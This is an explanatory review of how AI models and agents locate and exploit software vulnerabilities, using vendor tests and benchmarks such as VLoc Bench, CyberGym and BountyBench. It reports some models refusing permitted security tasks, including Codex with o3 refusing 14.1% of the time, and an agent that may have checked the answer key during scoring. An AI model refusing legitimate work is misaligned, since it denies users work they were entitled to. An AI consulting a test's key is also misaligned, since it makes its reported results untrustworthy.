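| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

In three of the four rows, slicing raised performance to the level of the function-only test. This suggests that the models could recognize the flaws and struggled with whole files mainly because of search. Examining every slice separately removes the need to pick out the right part of the file.

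The two companies' instructions, tools and scoring also differed, so slicing may not explain all of the difference in results. The scoring may explain the remaining row. Vidoc Security required runs to identify the same root cause, while Semgrep's runs get credit in the table for a partial explanation. None of GPT-5.4's eight function-only runs described all three components of the OpenBSD flaw.

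The company also tried flaws in three other programs. Both models found the one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs, but got only partial results on FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model examined the right function and detected that a check was missing, but misidentified the check and the harm that would follow.

Vidoc Security does not say how many false reports the agents made, although 41 of the 42 FreeBSD slices were outside the flawed function. If the agents wrongly flagged 5% of those 41, they would produce about two false reports for this file. The company sells tools for detecting, validating and prioritizing vulnerabilities, and it concludes that companies need such tools because access to a good model is not enough.

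### AISLE's whole-file test

*System Over Model* describes AISLE's second test, in which Fort used a scanner that reads a whole file, lists possible flaws and then filters them in several rounds. The model can search the rest of the project while filtering. Six models each examined the vulnerable FreeBSD file three times and the patched file three times.

| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that still reported it after the patch |
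|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

Three of these models had also been tested on the isolated function and its patched version. They found the flaw in all nine runs on the function and in six of nine on the file, a much smaller drop than in Semgrep's experiment. Scoring explains some of the difference, because Fort counted the flaw if it appeared anywhere in the findings left after filtering, while Semgrep's main score depended on the first finding. Counting every mention of the right function would raise Semgrep's FreeBSD total from 2 to 10 of 40. Fort had also tuned the scanner for memory errors of this kind.

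Across all the models in each test, false alarms on patched code fell from 12 of 18 runs to 1 of 18. The filter can read other files, including the one whose absence may have caused many of the earlier false alarms.

However, the new test uses the same lenient rule as Sun and colleagues, counting a false alarm only if it concerns the repaired flaw.

The choice of flaws also favours the scanner. For another test, Fort started with 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and picked the one that the scanner detected most reliably. Five of the six models still missed it at least once in three runs. Fort writes that some of the 15 were missed by every model and that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex findings.

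### A rerun on 50 files

*System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test of AISLE's scanner by clearbluejar, who teaches a course on this kind of work. The test used two models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. Both found the flaw when they scanned only the file containing it, but missed it in the first run on the surrounding part of FreeBSD, about 50 files and 20,000 lines.

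| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws listed | 157 | 173 |
| Findings accepted after filtering | 30 | 21 |
| Where the scanner lost the known flaw | At the first reading | In the final vote |
| Result when the author repeated that step | Found in 17 of 17 runs | Kept in 11 of 14 runs |

Gemma missed the flaw on the first reading, when the scanner looks for flaws. It considered whether the data copy could overflow, but dismissed the problem because of a check it had invented. This is still closer to an error of judgment than of recognition, because Gemma had identified the right lines and the right possible problem. It could have confirmed in the same function that there was no such check.

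GPT-OSS-20b recognized the flaw and reported it. The scanner then had the model judge the finding three times and dropped it after the verdicts "uncertain", "valid" and "uncertain". This was also a failure of judgment, caused partly by the voting rule. A rule that kept any finding with one "valid" vote would have kept this one.

Neither miss was a failure of localization, since the scanner had opened the right file and both models had examined the right function.

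Because the scanner reads each file separately, scanning 49 other files should not affect its chance of finding the flaw. The repeated runs are consistent with this. Gemma missed the flaw in only 1 of 18 readings, so that miss was probably bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b's filter was less reliable and dropped the flaw in 3 of the 14 repetitions.

Repeating a scan helps when misses are random. If a system has a two-in-three chance of finding a flaw in each independent run, it has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. But repetition also adds random false alarms, and it doesn't help with a flaw that the model misses every time. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, a July 2026 test on whole codebases, gives the leading general-purpose models a coverage score of only 0.15 and finds that they report almost the same flaws in every scan, so repeating those scans would add little.

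False alarms were a more lasting problem in the 50-file test. clearbluejar checked all 30 of Gemma's accepted findings against the code, and only one was a real defect, an unrelated fault that could make the program lock up. The post describes GPT-OSS-20b's 21 findings as much the same.

An additional filter checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. It reduced Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. The known flaw was not among Gemma's 30, so the author submitted it to the filter separately, and it passed all five times. Gemma's five remaining findings still needed checking by hand, and the post does not report whether the one real defect was among them.

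### If a model can read everything

AISLE's scanner reads every file rather than selecting some, which raises a serious objection to treating localization as a separate skill. Radiologists have to search because they can't look closely at every part of every scan. If a cheap model can read every file in turn, it doesn't have to guess where the flaws are, and a test that gives it the right file may fairly represent its real work.

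Fort tested the idea on the FreeBSD kernel, scanning about 35,000 files in ten hours with GPT-5.4 nano, a very cheap model. Everything described in the article, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100. The objection is largely right about file coverage, because a system that can afford to open almost every file will make few mistakes about which ones to open.

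Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* suggests that the surge in discoveries after Mythos may partly reflect a sharp rise in spending on the search, and that earlier models might have found some of the same flaws.

#### The arithmetic of false alarms

Reading every file gives a system far more chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of the files that have no flaw. Across 35,000 files, it would raise about 350 false alarms. Suppose also that 35 of the files contain a real flaw and that the system finds 72% of them, as in AISLE's whole-file test. It would then report about 25 real flaws along with the 350 false alarms, so about one report in 15 would be correct. For half the reports to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

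Small tests can't show whether a system is that accurate. For researchers to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1% per file, it would have to report nothing on about 300 files without flaws in a row. The whole-file test consisted of 18 runs on one patched file and counted only reports of one flaw.

The actual kernel scan left hundreds of findings after filtering, roughly as many as in the illustration. The 50-file test produced far more for its size, with 29 false findings. At that rate, 35,000 files would produce about 20,000. The rate probably doesn't hold for the rest of the kernel, because the 50 files handle network messages and so contain much code that looks dangerous. The two scans also used different models.

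False reports take up software maintainers' time. *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, by Calif, a security company that reported 15 kernel flaws to the project, describes maintainers of widely used projects as "drowning in reports" and their attention as the most expensive resource in the work. Calif therefore sends them only flaws it considers serious. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* warns that sorting through AI-written reports may start to delay repairs, and says that several programmes that pay for reports have either closed or banned AI-written ones.

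#### Where the search returns

Fort sorted the findings from the kernel scan by confidence score and reviewed only the top 30 to 40, with help from coding assistants. Some were real defects, and a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed one of them. Another appears to be a memory error about 26 years old, and the FreeBSD team was still assessing its seriousness when the article appeared. The experiment shows that a very cheap model can help people find new defects in a large, well-studied codebase.

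It does not show how many defects the scan missed. The article does not report whether the kernel scan recovered the known FreeBSD flaw, or where it would have ranked. If a scan leaves 350 findings and people review 35, they will not see a real flaw ranked 36th. Someone still has to choose where to look, but among reports instead of files. The ranking could easily be wrong, since the known flaw had a confidence of only 33% when the filter dropped it in the 50-file test.

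AISLE also received credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in April 2026, but in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort does not connect them with the kernel scan.

The scanner also skipped files too large to fit comfortably in a small model's context. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* found that the flaws missed by two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents failed to identify the function that reserves memory, so they missed that the program never released that memory.

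According to its documentation, AISLE's *nano-analyzer*, the scanner used in these tests, will probably also miss flaws that involve several files because it reads files one at a time. Its filter can look elsewhere in the project, but only to check a suspicion that came from a single file, so it doesn't help when no file looks suspicious by itself.

Closer reading is possible but more expensive. Vidoc Security reports that examining one file in slices cost less than $30. At $30 per file, examining 35,000 files would cost up to about $1 million. Prices are falling, so cost should matter less over time, but cheaper reading would not reduce false alarms.

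#### Systems that report little

Another approach is to let an agent choose what to read and report only the flaws it is confident about. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Codex and Claude Code each searched nine C and C++ projects or parts of projects, about nine million lines in total, for one class of flaw per project. Codex gave 22 warnings, of which 9% were false, and Claude Code gave 54, of which 74% were false. The study used Codex to label the warnings, including its own, but human reviewers checked a sample of the labels for warnings from all the tools and agreed with about 94% of that sample.

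These figures show that agents can search millions of lines without raising hundreds of false alarms. We can't tell how many flaws the agents missed, because nobody knows how many the nine projects contain. On a separate set of known C and C++ flaws, the two agents together found 131 in 220 attempts, or 60%.

The agents missed some of the flaws because they did not know what to look for. The researchers gave them a list of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory, then repeated the test on memory leaks. The share of leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. The list did not include the leaks' locations, but it made the relevant code easier to find, so much of the gain probably came from better localization.

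Mythos has also produced a report on the whole codebase of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's maintainer writes that the report described about twenty bugs with "barely any false positives". The maintainer presumes that the threshold for certainty was high. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, but there were more bugs left to find then, and they were easier to find.

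A high threshold for reporting flaws can hide many misses. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested systems on whole codebases for a flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws found. An earlier Claude model found 69% more of them, and the same share of its reports were correct. The comparison was uneven because Semgrep scored Mythos with a language model and the others with fixed rules, and Mythos was also looking for many other kinds of flaw.

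## Benchmarks that score where the flaw is

Nobody knows how many flaws a large codebase contains, so a scan of one can't show how many the scanner missed. Researchers can instead test agents on an old version of a program and use a later repair as the answer key.

### How VLoc Bench works

VLoc Bench, which Priyanshu and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this idea to whole repositories. Its 500 tasks come from public security advisories for 290 open-source repositories. Each advisory names a class of weakness and links to the repair. The agent receives the repository as it stood just before the repair and a general description of the class. The description of cross-site scripting, for example, is that the program puts user input into a web page without first making it safe. The agent does not see the advisory, the vulnerability's CVE number or any file names.

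The agent can run up to 15 read-only commands to list files, search for text or read code. It can't run the program or use the internet. It finishes by naming the files that contain the flaw or declaring that there is no flaw. The answer key is every source file that the repair changed, except tests, documentation and configuration. Half of the tasks have three or fewer files in the key, but 14.8% have ten or more.

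In a second phase, the agent receives the patched version with the same description and limits. The correct response is to name no files.

One of the easier tasks uses a small JavaScript package with a single file in the answer key. GPT-5.5 listed the package's files, read the right one in sections, searched for the code that makes special characters safe, and named the file. Llama-3.3-70B looked through the folders and ran several broad searches, but never read that file closely and submitted nothing.

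### File F1

The benchmark scores the first phase with a measure called File F1. Precision is the share of the named files that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the files in the key that the agent names. File F1 combines them:

File F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a repair changed three files. One agent names two files, one of which is among those three. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3, so its File F1 is 0.4. A second agent names ten files, including all three that changed. Its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1, so its File F1 is 0.46. The second agent scores slightly higher, although it gives a maintainer five times as many files to check. An agent that names only wrong files, or none, scores 0.

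A model's overall score is its average over the 500 tasks, so complete answers to a few tasks can produce the same score as partial answers to many.

### How well the models located flaws

Priyanshu and colleagues ran 27 language models three times each, along with four conventional code scanners. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored best, at 0.229. The best conventional scanner scored 0.086. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

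GPT-5.5 was often closer to the flaws than the average suggests. It named exactly the repaired files in 10% of tasks and at least one of them in another 26%.

The 27 models scored much lower on larger repositories, averaging 0.598 on the 20 tasks with repositories under 100 kilobytes and 0.058 on the 223 tasks with repositories over 10 megabytes. Most of the drop seems to fall between the 20 smallest repositories and all the others. The average over all 500 tasks was about 0.09, which implies an average of only about 0.08 for the repositories of intermediate size. A very small repository may have only a few files that could be the answer, so an agent can score well there with little skill at searching.

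Difficulty also depends on how a repository spreads out its code. In an analysis of about 40,000 runs, the strongest predictor of a high score was the share of the code in the five largest files. The severity of the flaw made almost no difference. Characteristics of the repository explained about 16% of the variation in scores on data held back from the analysis, while a model's size, type and family explained less than 1%. Some models were clearly better than others on average, but a model's type was of very little use in predicting which tasks it would solve.

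Repairs that span many files may be harder to locate too, although the evidence is mixed. *Antares* reports that scores on the same tasks collapsed when the answer key contained five or more files. But the number of files had almost no weight in Priyanshu and colleagues' analysis, which also accounted for the repository's size and layout. Such repairs may mostly occur in repositories that are hard to search anyway.

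### Staying silent after the repair

Models that were good at locating flaws were often bad at reporting nothing once the flaw was patched. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort named no files in 27.9% of the patched repositories. GPT-5 Nano named none in 86.8% of them, but its File F1 was only 0.024. That result is weak evidence of good judgment, since a program that never reported anything would score 100%, as the small model Granite-4.0-1B did.

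It is more informative to compare how often a model named any file before and after the repair. The benchmark's results allow this comparison for ten models, including these six:

| Model | File F1 | Named a file before the repair | Named a file after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22–0.23 | 84% | 72–81%, depending on effort |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 98% | 97% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 71% | 42% |
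| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 30% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.012 | 24% | 26% |

Most of these models named files almost as often after the repair as before it. The exception was GLM-5.2, which was silent more often after the repair. It may have been better at detecting that the flaw was gone, or it may have had more technical failures after the repair, because a run that fails or refuses the task also counts as silence. Qwen3.5-122B was silent more often than Gemini 3 Pro both before and after the repair, so its silence probably reflects a general tendency not to answer.

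A patched repository is a weaker test of judgment than a patched function. The repair usually changes only a few files, and an agent that opens none of them sees the same code in the patched and unpatched versions. It has no reason to change its answer, so its false alarm is at least partly a failure of localization. Some false alarms may also be real flaws of the same class that nobody has repaired.

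### The benchmark's own models

Priyanshu and several colleagues at Foundation AI, part of Cisco, worked on both the benchmark and three of the 27 models it tested. Those three, the Antares models, placed second, fourth and seventh in the first phase. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported in July that Cisco had released two of them, citing scores on the company's new benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* (2026), Cisco needed its own test because general coding benchmarks measure a different task.

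The team reports that the training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks. The Antares models still had an advantage because they had been trained on the same kind of task, with the same tools and a reward for naming the right files.

The training also helps explain why the models almost always reported a flaw. Every repository in the final stage of training contained a known vulnerability, and the reward discouraged the models from declaring a repository clean too early, so they may have learned that there is always something to find.

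The paper that introduced the Antares models reported results only for the first phase. The benchmark's paper later included the second phase, in which the three Antares models came last.

### How the searches failed

Priyanshu and colleagues sorted every imperfect run in the first phase by how it ended. They used fixed rules based on how many commands the agent ran and how its answer compared with the key.

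| Failure class | What happened | Share of imperfect runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted budget | Named no files after at least 13 commands | 32.3% |
| Premature termination | Named no files after at most 3 commands | 16.9% |
| Inconclusive search | Named no files after 4 to 12 commands | 9.9% |
| Wrong files | Named only wrong files | 27.4% |
| Overly broad, zero recall | Named only wrong files, and more than twice as many as the key contains | 2.4% |
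| Partial recall | Named at least one right file, and most of the named files were right | 8.5% |
| Overly broad | Named at least one right file, but most of the named files were wrong | 2.6% |

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B gave up within three commands in 75.3% of tasks. Qwen3.5-122B kept searching but used up its commands without naming a file in 66.2%. GPT-5.5 usually gave an answer, but in 48.2% of tasks it named only wrong files.

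These classes do not correspond to search, recognition and decision errors, because any of these errors can lead an agent to use up its budget or name only wrong files.

#### Whether 15 commands are enough

The most common failure was running out of commands, so the Antares team tested whether a higher limit would help GPT-5.5. Doubling the limit to 30 commands raised its score only slightly, and raising it to 100 lowered the score sharply. The team attributes the drop to the model exploring too much and losing confidence in the files it had already picked out. The experiment covered only GPT-5.5, and models that run out of commands more often might gain more from a higher limit.

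The amount of text each command returns may matter as much as the number of commands. When the team trained the Antares models, each command returned at most 2,000 characters. If the benchmark has the same cap, an agent can see at most 30,000 characters in 15 commands, less than 1% of a median-sized repository. By comparison, the radiologists in Rubin, Roos and colleagues' lung study covered about 27% of the lung.

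### Traces as a counterpart to gaze

A trace records an agent's commands and the text they returned, so it shows exactly which code the agent received. Eye tracking is less exact because it requires an assumption about how much a reader takes in around each point of gaze. A trace can therefore identify the clearest search errors, in which the agent never received the flawed code.

Text searches make it harder to tell whether an agent has examined a file. A search covers every file in the repository but returns only the matching lines, so an agent may see one line of a file without opening it. After training, the two smaller Antares models used 87–89% of their commands for such searches, while Antares-3B used 52% for searches and 37% to read files. A rule that counts a file as examined only when the agent opens it would therefore suit Antares-3B better than the smaller models.

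If the agent received the flawed code but passed over it, the trace has no viewing time to give even a rough idea of why, because the model receives a whole block of text at once. Priyanshu and colleagues note that their failure classes also can't show whether an agent misunderstood the weakness or chose an unproductive folder.

The final report offers another clue, because it shows which code the agent chose to mention. *VulContextBench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a change to a program introduces a vulnerability, and compares the code they retrieve with a verified set of relevant code. All seven leading models it tested viewed most of the relevant code but cited much less of it in their reports. An agent may leave out code because it missed the code's significance, considered the code and dismissed it, or left it out to keep the report short.

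These reading figures resemble those Sun and colleagues reported for ChainVul. They also have a similar limit, because an agent that starts from a particular change has less to search than one that starts from an unmarked repository.

People who read traces also disagree about what went wrong. When pairs of annotators sorted failed runs from the Linux study by Xue and colleagues, they agreed on the cause only 77.8% of the time, even though both had the correct answer and an analysis of the run.

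### What the answer key leaves out

VLoc Bench uses the files a repair changed as a stand-in for the flaw's location. A repair may add a check in one file to protect a dangerous operation in another. An agent that names only the file with the dangerous operation scores zero, although a maintainer who started there might soon find the right place for the repair.

Repairs also change files that contain no part of the flaw. Suppose a repair changes ten files, but only two contain the flaw. An agent that names exactly those two has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its File F1 is 0.33. The benchmark excludes repairs that change more than 50 files, but a perfect reviewer would probably still score below 1.

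An agent can also find a real flaw that nobody has repaired. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten leading models on 20 repositories with 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed, and concluded that agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. *PROBE* covers bugs in general, but if the same is true of vulnerabilities, some of the "wrong files" in VLoc Bench contain real flaws, and agents score low partly because they report flaws the benchmark doesn't count.

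Refusals and memory can also affect the comparison between models. A refusal scores zero in the first phase but counts as correct in the second. GPT-5 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5 Mini at locating flaws, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made GPT-5 more reluctant to do security work. Memory could raise scores, since only 21 of the 500 vulnerabilities became public in 2026, and a model may have seen repairs for the earlier ones during training.

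The models are also no longer the newest. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the benchmark includes no Claude models because running one would have cost more than $600. The scores are therefore better evidence of what makes a repository hard to search than of how well current models search it.

### Files, functions and lines

A correct file name may still leave a maintainer with thousands of lines to read. Xue and colleagues removed the part of the search that VLoc Bench measures by telling agents which files to inspect. Only 24.4% of runs then named the right function, and 18.3% named both the right function and the right statement.

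The remaining difficulty depended strongly on the type of flaw. When a program wrote beyond the memory it had reserved, agents named the right function in 66.3% of runs, and in nearly all of those they also named the right statement. For locking errors, in which parts of a program fail to coordinate their access to shared data, agents named the right function in 8.7% of runs, and in only about one in five of those did they name the right statement. An agent that has reached the right function can often spot a copy that is too large for its destination, but recognizing a locking error may require knowing what other parts of the program are doing at the same time.

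*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an entire repository and the title and description of a security advisory. An agent had to identify the entry point, where an outsider's input can trigger the problem, and the critical operation, where the harm takes effect. Both had to be within five lines of the reference answer. The best combination of model and scaffold found at least one correct pair for 22.6% of the 31 hardest advisories.

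The researchers examined 347 failures on these advisories. In 26.8%, the agent named neither of the right files, and in 29.7% it named a right file but no right line. In another 23.1%, it found the critical operation but missed the entry point. Agents therefore often found the right area of the code without establishing how an attacker could reach it, which a test that scored only files would count as a success.

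### Crash evidence and T2L-ARVO

Developers often begin with a crash instead of a class of weakness. *From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents T2L-ARVO, a test built from 50 known flaws in C and C++ projects, ten for each of five families of crash. The paper's agent runs the faulty program and gets a crash report that lists the functions active at the time. One score measures whether the agent finds the right chunk of code, roughly the size of a function, and another measures whether it finds the exact lines.

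| Model | Right chunk | Right lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5 | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 37.4% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o-mini found the right chunk as often as GPT-5 but did only about half as well at finding the exact lines. A test that scored only chunks would not have shown this difference.

The gap between the chunk and line scores does not show how many flaws an agent lost from one step to the next. When the agent followed several chains of reasoning in parallel, Qwen3 Next 80B scored 54.8% on lines and 51.2% on chunks. Every correct line lies inside a correct chunk, so the two scores must weight the answers differently. The best line score was that 54.8%, and the best chunk score was 58.0%, from GPT-5 with the same method.

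GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored zero on both measures without the component that collects and analyses the crash evidence. Xi and colleagues take this as proof of the component's importance. But models in other tests found flaws without any crash evidence, so the zeros suggest that this agent cannot work without the component. The result does not show how well either model could search with a scaffold meant for reading source code.

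The scores may also be too high. In a worked example, the agent compares its candidates with the answer key between rounds. If it also did this in the scored runs, it could have used the key to decide whether to keep searching. All the models in the table are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

A larger test suggests that agents still struggle to locate a flaw when they have evidence from a crash. *FaultLoc* gives agents a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw for each of 900 vulnerabilities in widely used projects. Even the leading agents' answers overlapped with only 40% of the faulty lines, and the agents often named the wrong file. A crash can occur far from the mistake that caused it, so the crash report may lead an agent to the wrong place.

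### Semgrep's whole-codebase test

For its August 2026 test of many models, Semgrep used an answer key based on human review. Reviewers judged 144 of 275 reports from four codebases to be real cases of the flaw that lets users open other people's records. That flaw usually comes from a missing permission check, so there may be no suspicious line for a text search to find.

| Model | Share of the known flaws found | Share of reports that were correct |
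|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% |

The models differed much more in how many flaws they found than in how often their reports were correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most accurate reports but found the fewest flaws. Opus 5 may have led because it searched better or because it was more likely to report uncertain findings. The test can't separate these explanations because it did not record which code the models had read.

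The figures are provisional. Semgrep writes that the rule for matching reports to known flaws changed its results enough that it is rerunning the comparison.

A much smaller search area can produce higher scores. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents 265 code changes, each containing a known vulnerability. The changes covered at most 30 files and 2,000 changed lines. Eight agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. The flaws and programming languages differed from Semgrep's, so the smaller search area may explain only part of the higher scores.

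| Test | What the agent receives | What it must find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priyanshu and colleagues | A repository and a class of weakness | The files that the repair changed | File F1 of 0.229 |
| Ji and colleagues | A repository and a security advisory | An entry point and a critical operation | 22.6% of the hardest advisories |
| Xi and colleagues | A project and evidence from a crash | The right chunk and the exact lines | 58.0% for chunks, 54.8% for lines |
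| Semgrep | A codebase | Known flaws of one type | 38.2% without a custom scaffold |
| *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* | One code change | The vulnerability in that change | 78.1% |

The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. In Semgrep's test, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, a wider gap than between the best and worst models without custom scaffolds. The highest score with a custom scaffold was 72.2%. Semgrep sells such a scaffold and credits its performance partly to how it selects code for the model to read, so at least part of the gain would come from localization.

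However, security scaffolds do not always help. In the test on code changes, Codex Security more often reported no flaw, while a scaffold from Anthropic found more flaws at a higher cost.

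## Exploit tests and discovery campaigns, which score only the result

Location benchmarks compare an agent's answer with a list of files or lines. An outcome test checks only whether the agent crashed a program or produced a working exploit (an attack that takes advantage of a flaw), and doesn't record how the agent reached that result. The result is hard to dispute, and an agent gets full credit even if it describes the flaw differently from the people who repaired it.

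Outcome tests also require the agent to demonstrate the flaw, a step beyond localization, recognition and judgment. Suppose one agent reaches 30% of the flaws and then succeeds 90% of the time at each of noticing, judging and demonstrating them. A second agent reaches 90% of the flaws and is just as good at noticing and judging them, but succeeds only 30% of the time at demonstrating them. Both score about 22%. Better search could more than triple the first agent's score, but could raise the second's only to about 24%.

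High scores are more informative than low ones. An agent that scores 90% must have completed every necessary step in at least 90% of cases, while one that scores 20% may have been excellent at every step but one.

Even a success may not show that the agent understood the flaw. Security researchers often use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. A fuzzer can expose a flaw without recognizing anything in the code, and so can an agent that tries enough inputs.

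### CyberGym and its four levels of help

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, most of them written in C or C++. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, found them all. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired version. A tool called a sanitizer stops the program and reports an error when the program misuses memory, so nobody has to judge the result.

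The benchmark has four levels, each of which gives the agent more information. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

| Level | What the agent receives | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the repair | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a crash report with function names and line numbers | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the repair and the repaired code | 17.1% |

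The description nearly tripled the success rate. It is typically about 24 words long and gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Wang and colleagues removed flaws whose descriptions were too vague, so most of the remaining descriptions indicate roughly where to look. The gain from Level 0 to Level 1 therefore reflects help with both locating and recognizing the flaw. It also reflects a change in the goal, since an agent at Level 0 may crash the program through another flaw and get no credit.

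At Level 3, the agent could see exactly which lines the developers had changed, but it failed 83% of the time. Few of those failures can be due to not finding the flaw, so the difficulty was more likely in building an input that triggers it. At Level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 43.5% of cases where the known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, but in only about 5% of those where it was between 100 and 1,000 bytes. A longer input usually means the program reads a complicated file format, which the agent has to get right before the program will run the flawed code. Radiology's scheme has no such step, because radiologists can report a suspicious spot without having to biopsy it.

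Scores have risen a great deal since GPT-4.1. The best result in the original study was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 Level 1 tasks. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Current agents can therefore nearly always find and demonstrate a memory error that someone has described to them.

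Level 1 now barely distinguishes the best systems. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. depthfirst, a security company, attributes other failures to faults in the test, such as descriptions that do not match the repair. It adds that companies still mostly publish Level 1 results, although Level 0 is closer to finding an unknown flaw.

### BountyBench

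*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 software systems. Organizations had paid outside researchers between $40 and $30,485 for reporting each one. In the Detect task, the agent must find and exploit a flaw without any hint. In the Exploit task, it receives the full report on a particular flaw and must exploit it. In the Patch task, it must repair a flaw from a description. Each agent had up to three attempts.

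| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The agent with GPT-4.1 exploited more than half of the flaws when it had the reports but found none by itself. The agent that was best at exploiting flaws exploited 67.5% of them but found fewer than the Codex agent, which exploited 47.5%. That difference in detection is only three flaws across 40 tasks, but skill at exploiting a known flaw is still a poor guide to skill at finding one. These models date from 2025, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

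A submission in the Detect task usually counts if the exploit works on the current version of the system and fails on at least one repaired version. A crash alone doesn't show which flaw the agent used, but this rule does. However, an agent generally gets no credit for a real flaw missing from the benchmark's list unless the exploit also does visible damage, such as stopping the server.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two hints between Detect and Exploit. The first gives the flaw's CWE class, and the second adds the title of the original report. Agents succeeded more often with more information. With the class alone, the eight agents' combined bounties rose from $9,700 to $18,705, although two agents earned less with the class hint. The class doesn't give the flaw's location, so some of the original difficulty must have been in knowing what to look for. A few large bounties can dominate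 these totals, so the totals are a rough measure of how many flaws the agents found.

An outcome test counts a refusal as a failure, so some failures don't reflect a lack of skill. Codex with o3 refused to do the work 14.1% of the time.

In its tests on web applications, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates localization more cleanly than CyberGym and BountyBench, where no hint gives the location alone. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the application's address. The next level adds which pages contain vulnerabilities, and the last adds the type of each one. Comparing results at the first two levels shows how much an agent gains from being told which pages are vulnerable.

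### Finding some flaw or finding a particular one

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends CyberGym to cover the whole process from finding a flaw to repairing it. Its 920 tasks come from 139 projects, and a typical project has about 613,000 lines of code. In the easier version, the agent receives a crash report and the input that caused the crash, and only has to repair the flaw. In the full version, it receives the code and the tools to build and run the program. It must find a flaw, crash the program and write a repair that prevents the crash without breaking anything else.

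Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10.

| Model | Repaired the flaw when given the crash | Full version: crashed the program | Also made a valid repair | The repair fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

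Once the agents had crashed a program, they produced a valid repair more than 90% of the time, so Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. The test does not show which part of discovery is hard. An agent that never caused a crash may not have opened the right file, or it may have understood the flaw but failed to build an input that triggers it.
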